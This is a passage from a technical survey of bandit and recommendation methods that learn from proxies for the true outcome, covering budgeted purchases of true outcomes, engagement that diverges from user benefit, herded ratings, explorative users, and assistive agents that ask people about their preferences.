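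In all three tests, the method achieved a higher long-term reward than policies that treated every user alike, usually with a small loss in short-term reward. Training only on short-term feedback led to worse long-term results. But the long-term outcomes came from simulations or a language model's judgement, and in the video test the researchers built in preferences that clicks did not reveal. The method needs a family that contains a policy that is good in the long term, since the upper level can only choose among the policies in that family.

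### Buying a limited number of true outcomes

Sometimes the true outcome is available but expensive. A health app can record activity automatically, for example, but needs a clinical assessment to learn whether a patient's health has improved. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose an algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, that uses the surrogate to decide when to pay for the true outcome. Each round has the same order of events:

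1. The learner sees the context x.
2. It chooses an action a.
3. It observes the surrogate S at no cost.
4. It decides whether to buy the true outcome Y*.
5. It updates its policy.

The learner can obtain exactly B true outcomes in T rounds. In each round, it sees the surrogate after choosing an action but before deciding whether to obtain the true outcome.

The learner starts with N candidate policies and gives each a weight that rises with the evidence for that policy. It chooses actions at random, in proportion to the weights of the policies that recommend them, with a little extra exploration. Two factors determine the chance of a purchase.

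The first is decision relevance, which measures how much the outcome could help distinguish the candidate policies. When the policies disagree, and if we ignore the extra exploration, an action chosen with probability p has a relevance of 1 or (1 − p)/p, whichever is larger. For example, if policies with 90% of the weight recommend one action and the rest recommend another, the relevance is 1 for the first action and 9 for the second. If all policies recommend the same action, the relevance is 0 because the outcome cannot change their ranking.

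The second factor is the uncertainty that remains after the learner sees the surrogate. A model h predicts Y* from the context, action and surrogate, and a second model estimates h's typical error, τ. Relevance sets a basic purchase probability b₀, which the surrogate then adjusts:

b = b₀ · τ / (average of τ over the possible surrogates).

Suppose b₀ is 10%, and τ is 0.4 for a quarter of surrogate values and 0.1 for the rest. The average τ is 0.175, so the learner buys 23% of outcomes in the more uncertain cases and 6% in the rest. It still buys 10% overall, but the variance due to missing outcomes is 36% lower than if it bought 10% in every case. The full algorithm blends b with b₀ and keeps the probability above a minimum whenever the outcome is relevant. It also adjusts the probabilities over time to spend exactly B.

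### Why a wrong surrogate model does not bias the learner

The learner updates its policy weights with a corrected estimate of the outcome:

h + (Y* − h)/b if it buys the outcome, and h if it doesn't.

Dividing by b makes each outcome the learner obtains also count for similar cases in which it obtained none. The correction is applied with probability b, so its average is b · (E[Y*] − h)/b = E[Y*] − h. Adding h gives E[Y*], whatever the value of h.

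In the lender example, h might give a borrower on the first plan who paid the first instalment a 76% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 67%. Suppose b is 10%. The estimate is then 0.76 nine times in ten. Otherwise, it is 0.76 + 0.24/0.1 = 3.16 if the borrower repays and 0.76 − 0.76/0.1 = −6.84 if not. The estimate averages 0.67, which matches the true figure.

A poor model therefore reduces the estimate's precision without biasing it. This holds only if b is positive wherever the outcome matters. As with selective labels, the estimate would be biased if purchases depended on unrecorded information that predicts Y*.

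### What a limited budget costs

Lee and Kosorok prove that, with high probability, the regret compared with the best of the N policies is at most of order

√(KT log N) · (1 + √(T/B)),

ignoring further logarithmic factors. K is the number of actions. The first part is the usual rate for a bandit that sees every true outcome. With T = 1,000,000 and B = 10,000, the learner buys 1% of outcomes and the second part is 1 + √100 = 11. For 5 actions and 100 policies, this raises the bound from about 4,800 to 53,000, or 0.05 per round, up to constants and logarithms.

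When B is much smaller than T, the bound per round is close to √(K log N / B), which does not depend on T. Observing more surrogates does not improve this worst-case rate. The learner has roughly the guarantee of an ordinary bandit after B rounds, so its regret per round approaches zero only if it keeps obtaining outcomes.

A matching lower bound shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) on every problem. The proof uses a surrogate that never changes and so provides no information, but an algorithm can do better when the surrogate is informative. The upper bound compares the learner only with its own N policies, which may all be poor.

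### When the surrogate shows only which outcomes to buy

A surrogate can be valuable even if it carries no information about which action is better. In an example by Lee and Kosorok, there are two actions, and the learner doesn't know which one is right. In each round, the surrogate S is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, whatever the action. If S = 0, the true outcome is 1/2 for either action. If S = 1, it is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The average outcome is 1/2 + q/2 for the right action and 1/2 − q/2 for the wrong one, so choosing the wrong action lowers the average outcome by q.

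A learner that sees S before buying waits for the first round with S = 1, buys that outcome, and knows the right action from then on. Before that round it guesses, losing q/2 per round on average. This lasts about 1/q rounds, so the learner's total expected regret is at most 1/2, however large T is.

A learner that has to decide before seeing S wastes most of its purchases. Each one is informative with probability q, so it expects at most qB informative purchases, and the chance of having none is at least 1 − qB. As long as it has none, it can only guess. Its regret, in the worse of the two cases, is therefore at least

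(qT/2) · (1 − qB).

This is largest when q = 1/(2B), which gives

(T/(4B)) · (1/2) = T/(8B).

Over a million rounds with 100 purchases, a learner that buys without seeing S loses at least 1,250, while one that sees S before buying loses at most 1/2. With 10,000 purchases, the first learner's lower bound falls to 12.5, so seeing S first matters most when the budget is small.

The contrast holds even when a single informative outcome can't identify the right action with certainty. If such an outcome indicates the right action only three times in four, the lower bound becomes T/(16B). The learner that sees S first still has bounded regret if B is at least 8 log T, which is about 111 purchases for a million rounds.

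### Tests of the purchasing rule

Lee and Kosorok simulated problems with 8 actions, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 observed outcomes. The surrogate contained information about how uncertain the outcome was but not about which action was better. Over 64 simulated environments, the full algorithm had substantially lower regret than versions that used only relevance, only remaining uncertainty or neither, and it also did better than a version that observed the first 3,000 outcomes. Seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to observe an outcome gave no advantage when the surrogate contained no information about uncertainty, as the theory predicts. A surrogate helped more when it was informative in cases where the policies disagreed.

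A second test used KuaiRec, a dataset that covers almost every pairing of a set of users with a set of short videos. The learner chose one of five videos in each of 22,417 rounds. The surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds. The outcome was the share of the video watched, capped at 100%, and the learner could observe it in only a limited share of rounds. The test compared the full algorithm with the version that used only relevance, at limits from 2% to 24% of rounds.

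The full algorithm's advantage was clearest at budgets of 4% to 8%. At 2%, it spent 77% of its budget on an initial phase that collected every outcome, so little of the budget was left for the surrogate to guide. At the highest budgets, both versions collected enough outcomes to learn well. Lower regret during learning did not always lead to a better final policy. The repeated runs varied the order of cases and the algorithm's random choices but used the same table of users and videos, so they don't show how the results would vary with other users.

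The "true" outcome in this test is also a form of engagement, which may differ from how much viewers benefit. The method treats the purchased outcome as the goal, so it cannot detect an error in it. It also assumes that a purchase reveals the outcome before the next round and doesn't change later cases. A ten-year loan would violate the first assumption because no payment can reveal today whether the borrower will repay, so the lender still has to predict the outcome or wait. A health assessment that prompted patients to exercise more would violate the second.

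## Learning what users want from what they do

A video site never observes whether an evening of watching was worth the person's time, whereas a lender can wait to see whether a loan is repaid. The site therefore infers what people want from what they do. Here the proxy r is a person's behaviour, such as a click, a rating or the length of a visit, and r* is the benefit to that person.

This inference relies on revealed preference, the premise that people's choices show what is best for them. If someone watches another video when they could have left the site, the premise implies that watching was better for them than leaving. Operators who accept this premise can expect that maximising viewing time will also maximise the benefit to users.

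### Two systems in one user

People often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or the bowl out of reach.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A visit works as follows:

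- System 2 decides whether to visit the site at all, based on the expected benefit of the whole visit.
- Each item has an average value v to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q.
- Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere.
- With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

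System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user stays for as long as system 1 keeps reacting, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Therefore

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The site observes only the session length. The table shows what happens as p rises, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high p "moreish".

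| p | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If a site gradually raised p, sessions would almost double in length before users suddenly quit. If it kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95, sessions would also double, to 20 items, but so would the benefit. The site couldn't distinguish the two cases using session lengths alone.

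### Content that separates engagement from benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the most beneficial content, it must have either a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v. The second case can happen without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose a short set of instructional videos has v = 3 and q = 0.8, while a long one has v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. With p = 0 and W = 1, the short set leads to 5 views and a benefit of 10, and the long one to 10 views and a benefit of 5.

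A higher p can help users, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose v = 2 + p in the example from the table. Benefit then rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of 14.7 near p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.95, where sessions last 29.5 items and the benefit is zero. A site that tested only small increases from p = 0 would find that engagement and benefit rise together.

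Maximising engagement is reasonably safe if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p is never above a, and v always lies within b of some value v₀, the loss in benefit is at most

2b · (average session length under the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a).

With a = b = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of 10 items, this is about 1.1, compared with a total benefit of about 10.

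A site doesn't know p, q or v, but surveys can provide some of this information. They yield far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a reliable measure of what users want on a particular site. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower reported satisfaction, the site should rely less on engagement.

Comparing long and short sessions under the same content is a weaker check. At p = 0.5 in the table, 20-item sessions have an average benefit of 17.5, against 7.6 for 10-item sessions, because a long session usually means that system 2 stayed interested. Yet raising p from 0 to 0.5 made users worse off. Correlations across people were just as unreliable for the marketing surrogates in the previous section.

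Users can also be asked in a survey how much of their time on the site they regret, which gives an estimate of p/(1 − p). Minimising regretted time is not a suitable goal in itself, because regretted time would be zero if nobody visited, and in the example with v = 2 + p, the best content causes about two unwanted views per session.

The effect of design features also depends on the content. Suppose that, on average, one item in ten is a reminder to take a break. These reminders have no value, never appeal to system 1 and never satisfy system 2. At p = 0.9, they shorten the average session from 19 items to about 15 and raise the benefit from 1 to 4.6. At p = 0.5, they lower the benefit from 9 to 8.1.

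The model is theoretical and leaves out habit formation, in which past use changes what people enjoy later. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that only the far-sighted self's preferences count. They do cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier, which is hard to explain if people's use of it always reflects what they want.

### Choices that hide the size of the benefit

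Engagement can mislead even if people always choose what is best for them, because a choice shows which option is better but not by how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a site that shows two items per round to a user who picks the better one or neither. The value of an item is a base value V plus random variation, and picking neither has a base value of zero. With the usual assumption about the random part, called the logit model,

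chance of picking an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

average benefit = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂).

Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − s)/s to a small share s of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value over all users is zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them.

| Items shown | Ordinary user picks one | Ordinary user's benefit | Fan picks one | Fan's benefit |
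|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 1.86 | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 76% | 1.41 | almost 100% | 99 |

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a site maximises engagement by showing only popular items, even if it also counts future engagement. The site then never learns who the fans are. In one example, showing a niche item instead of a popular one raises engagement by 16 percentage points for the one user in a hundred who is a fan and lowers it by 9 points for everyone else. Averaged over all users, the benefit missed by showing only popular items is about 1 per round, more than half of the 1.86 that users get.

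The alternative policy, PEAR, starts by showing one item of each type. It continues as long as the probability that the user is a fan, given their choices so far, is at or above its initial value. Once the probability falls below that value, PEAR permanently switches to popular items. Fans almost always pick the niche item, whereas ordinary users pick it about 9% of the time, so an ordinary user sees mixed recommendations for only about 1.1 rounds on average. The table compares PEAR with the policy that maximises engagement, in the limit where fans are very rare. The discount factor is the weight the site gives the next round relative to the current one.

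| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

PEAR never measures benefit, but it relies on information that users' choices alone could not provide. It requires knowing the value of popular items, the share of users who are fans, and how much fans gain. Users must also recognise the better item before they choose it, and their tastes must stay the same. Showing two items at once also matters, because ordinary users can still pick a popular item while the site looks for fans.

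Fans of niche items receive all of the large gain, so its size depends on how much those items are worth to them. If the items were worth 2 to them instead of 99, finding the fans would raise average benefit by less than 1%. Besbes and colleagues also simulate a policy that needs no prior knowledge of these values. It shows both types of item for a fixed number of rounds and then only the type that the user picked more often. When few users valued niche items, this policy also produced much more benefit, with little loss of engagement for a patient site. They leave inconsistent preferences for future work, so the results don't cover users whose system 1 makes the choices.

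### How users can steer the system

Users can also try to correct the site's behaviour by refusing what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers each user's type from what they accept and refuse.

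Suppose someone wants calm music at work but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs hold their attention for 10 minutes on average and are worth 0.8 to them, while calm music holds it for 4 minutes and is worth 1. The algorithm gains more from playing the singer's songs unless the listener refuses them more than 60% of the time. Many other listeners want the singer at that moment, which makes the algorithm more likely to start with those songs.

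When the influence of other listeners is strong, the listener has to give up some benefit to be recognised. Let γ be the weight that the listener gives to the next interaction relative to the current one. Always accepting the singer is worth 0.8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays if γ is above 0.8. In general, a user steers the algorithm only if their planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds

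r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of the better item and r_a that of the tempting one. For this listener, the threshold is five interactions. If the singer's music were worth 0.95, it would be 20, although the listener would then lose less by giving in. A listener with a shorter horizon always accepts the singer and loses 0.2 per interaction forever.

A small button for showing disinterest reduces the threshold. Suppose clicking it costs the listener 0.05 in effort. The listener can then reveal their type by clicking while still accepting the singer almost 40% of the time, so the signal costs less than a complete refusal. The threshold falls to

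(1 − 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.65 interactions.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that nobody clicks the button when shown the item they value most, and that the algorithm knows how every type of user behaves. A real system would have to learn how each type behaves, and could misinterpret clicks until it did.

### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

Users' ratings can be biased because people tend to agree with ratings they have already seen, even though asking for ratings seems more direct than watching what users do. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, cite an experiment by Muchnik and co-authors in which a forum post that received one artificial upvote was more likely to attract real ones. Unlike a fixed bias against a group, this herding depends on the item's past ratings.

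In their model, an item pleases each user with probability θ, its quality. The bandit algorithm sees only whether the user's rating is positive. In one form of herding, the chance of a positive rating depends on the quality and on ρ, the share of earlier ratings that were positive:

chance of a positive rating = F(θ, ρ).

The share of positive ratings, ρ, eventually settles where F(θ, ρ) = ρ. For example, if F = 0.5θ + 0.4ρ², an item that pleases 80% of users settles at 50% positive ratings, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A learner that knows F can solve this equation for the true quality θ. Tang and Ho add confidence margins to these estimates and prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Their proof requires that quality affects ratings and that earlier ratings influence later ones less than one for one.

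Stronger herding slows learning. Suppose F is a weighted average of θ and ρ. If users give their own experience a weight of at least one half, regret grows about as slowly as it would with unbiased ratings. If they give it a weight of one quarter, halving the margin of error takes 16 times as many ratings, instead of the usual four times.

In the other form of herding, users also consider how many people have rated the item. They treat their own experience as equivalent to m ratings and combine it with the n earlier ones:

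chance of a positive rating = (mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

With m = 10, a user's own experience has a weight of 10% after 90 ratings and 1% after 990. The share of positive ratings still settles, but at a random level that depends heavily on the first few users. If two items please 60% and 40% of users and both receive unlimited ratings, the worse item ends up with the higher share of positive ratings about 17% of the time.

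In this case, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T, even if it knows the formula and uses every rating in order. The information a new rating adds about θ falls roughly as 1/n², so even infinitely many ratings provide only a finite amount. When users respond only to the average, their own experience keeps a constant weight, so the information keeps accumulating.

The learner therefore has to change what users see. Tang and Ho consider hiding the earlier ratings from some users, assuming that people who see no ratings give unbiased ones. If the site hides ratings from the first 10,000 of a million users and then always shows the item it had chosen most often, the regret bound is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of items. They describe this as a toy example. They suggest that the same problem could affect police patrols if officers who know an area's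 record of reported crime stop more people there.

### Users who are still exploring

Users may also respond before they know what they like. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts or rejects each recommendation and learns how good each accepted item was. The system observes only the user's decisions. The user keeps a confidence interval for each item and rejects an item only if its whole interval lies below another item's.

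Users may accept an option only because they are still curious, but when they reject one, it shows that they consider another option clearly better. An early rejection can still be wrong, because a few unlucky experiences may have put the user off the best option. The system can't observe those experiences, so it has to wait until the user is better informed.

High confidence therefore requires many more trials. A bandit that sees the rewards can identify the best option with an error probability of δ after a number of trials proportional to log(1/δ). A system that learns from the choices of a typical explorative user needs a number proportional to 1/δ. Reducing the error probability from 10% to 0.1% takes about three times as many trials in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem, because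 the chance that the user misjudges an option falls only in proportion to 1/n after n accepted recommendations. It falls faster for users who are more willing to explore.

The algorithm has two phases. The first helps the user gain experience. The algorithm recommends one option until the user rejects it, then moves to another, and continues this way until the user has accepted enough recommendations. In the second phase, it repeatedly recommends the remaining option with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any option the user rejects. The table compares the algorithm with track-and-stop, a standard algorithm that treats acceptances as ordinary rewards, on 1,000 simulated problems per row.

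| Options | Permitted error | Recommendations, new algorithm | Success, new algorithm | Recommendations, track-and-stop | Success, track-and-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 787 | 100% | 1,123 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 1% | 4,017 | 100% | 3,223 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 40,246 | 100% | 37,931 | 97.0% |

Track-and-stop missed its target in the last two rows because early responses misled it. The simulated users followed the assumed rule exactly. When 10% of responses were random instead, a variant that waited for several rejections before dropping an option still did fairly well, succeeding 96.5% of the time with 100 options and a permitted error of 5%. The numbers of recommendations are realistic only if each option is a category, such as a video genre, rather than a single item.

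### Helpers that don't know the goal

The same problem arises when a machine acts on a person's behalf. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is learning which actions are rewarding. The robot sees which actions the person tries but not the rewards.

They give necessary and sufficient conditions for the robot to succeed, and find that a person who does better alone may do worse with the robot's help. The team's performance depends on how much the person's choices reveal about the rewards. For example, someone who repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one reveals every result to the robot. Someone who switches only after a long run of bad results may earn more alone but reveals less. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*,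 extend the problem to people who avoid risk. Their robot observes the rewards and uses a model of the person's risk aversion to correct for it, which improved the team's results in a brief evaluation.

A robot could also ask the person directly, but questions take up the person's time and attention. Freedman et al. (2023) introduced hidden-utility bandits to study learners that never observe their reward and have to learn about it from people. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) builds on this idea with a problem in which the learner loses 1 unit of reward for each question it asks.

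Each action a in their problem leads to outcome 1 with probability φₐ and to outcome 0 otherwise. The person's preference for outcome 1 is θₐ, a number between 0 and 1, and their preference for outcome 0 is 1 − θₐ. The average reward of the action is therefore

φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ).

If φₐ = 0.9, the reward is 0.82 when θₐ = 0.9 and 0.18 when θₐ = 0.1. Trying the action reveals only φₐ. To learn θₐ, the agent has to ask the person, who answers "yes" with probability θₐ.

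Thompson sampling, the method used for the podcast recommendations in the previous section, fails here because it takes only actions that might turn out to be the best. Asking a question is never the best action, since it always subtracts 1 from the total reward, while every other action has an average reward of at least zero. The algorithm therefore never asks, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

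An agent that explores for a fixed number of rounds and then stops also has regret proportional to T, because there is always some chance that it stopped with the wrong answer. But a designer who knows T can lengthen the exploration phase to about T^(2/3) rounds. The regret from exploring and the expected regret from a wrong choice are then both about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

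Information-directed sampling instead decides in every round whether a question is worth its cost. It chooses the mixture of actions with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / (expected information gained).

Suppose the best-looking action has an expected regret of 0.2 and yields 0.002 units of information, while a question has an expected regret of 1.7 and yields 0.2 units. The ratio of squared expected regret to information is 20 for always taking the action and about 14 for always asking, but only 5.6 for asking 11% of the time and taking the action otherwise. The expected regret of the best-looking action falls as the agent learns. If the expected regret of asking fell by the same amount and the information yields stayed the same, the agent would stop asking once the best-looking action's expected regret was below about 0.03.

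Jeon and Van Roy prove that this method's regret over T rounds grows at most like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. With 16 actions and a question for each, the exact bound gives no useful guarantee until about a billion rounds, because before then it is larger than the greatest possible loss. In simulations of ten random problems of this size, the method did much better than the bound, and its regret appeared to grow like √T. Agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds and then stopped had much higher regret.

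In this problem, the person's answers depend on the same θₐ that determines the reward, so the agent can always learn the goal by asking enough questions. If people's answers differed systematically from what benefits them, the agent would incur a penalty for each question and still learn a proxy.
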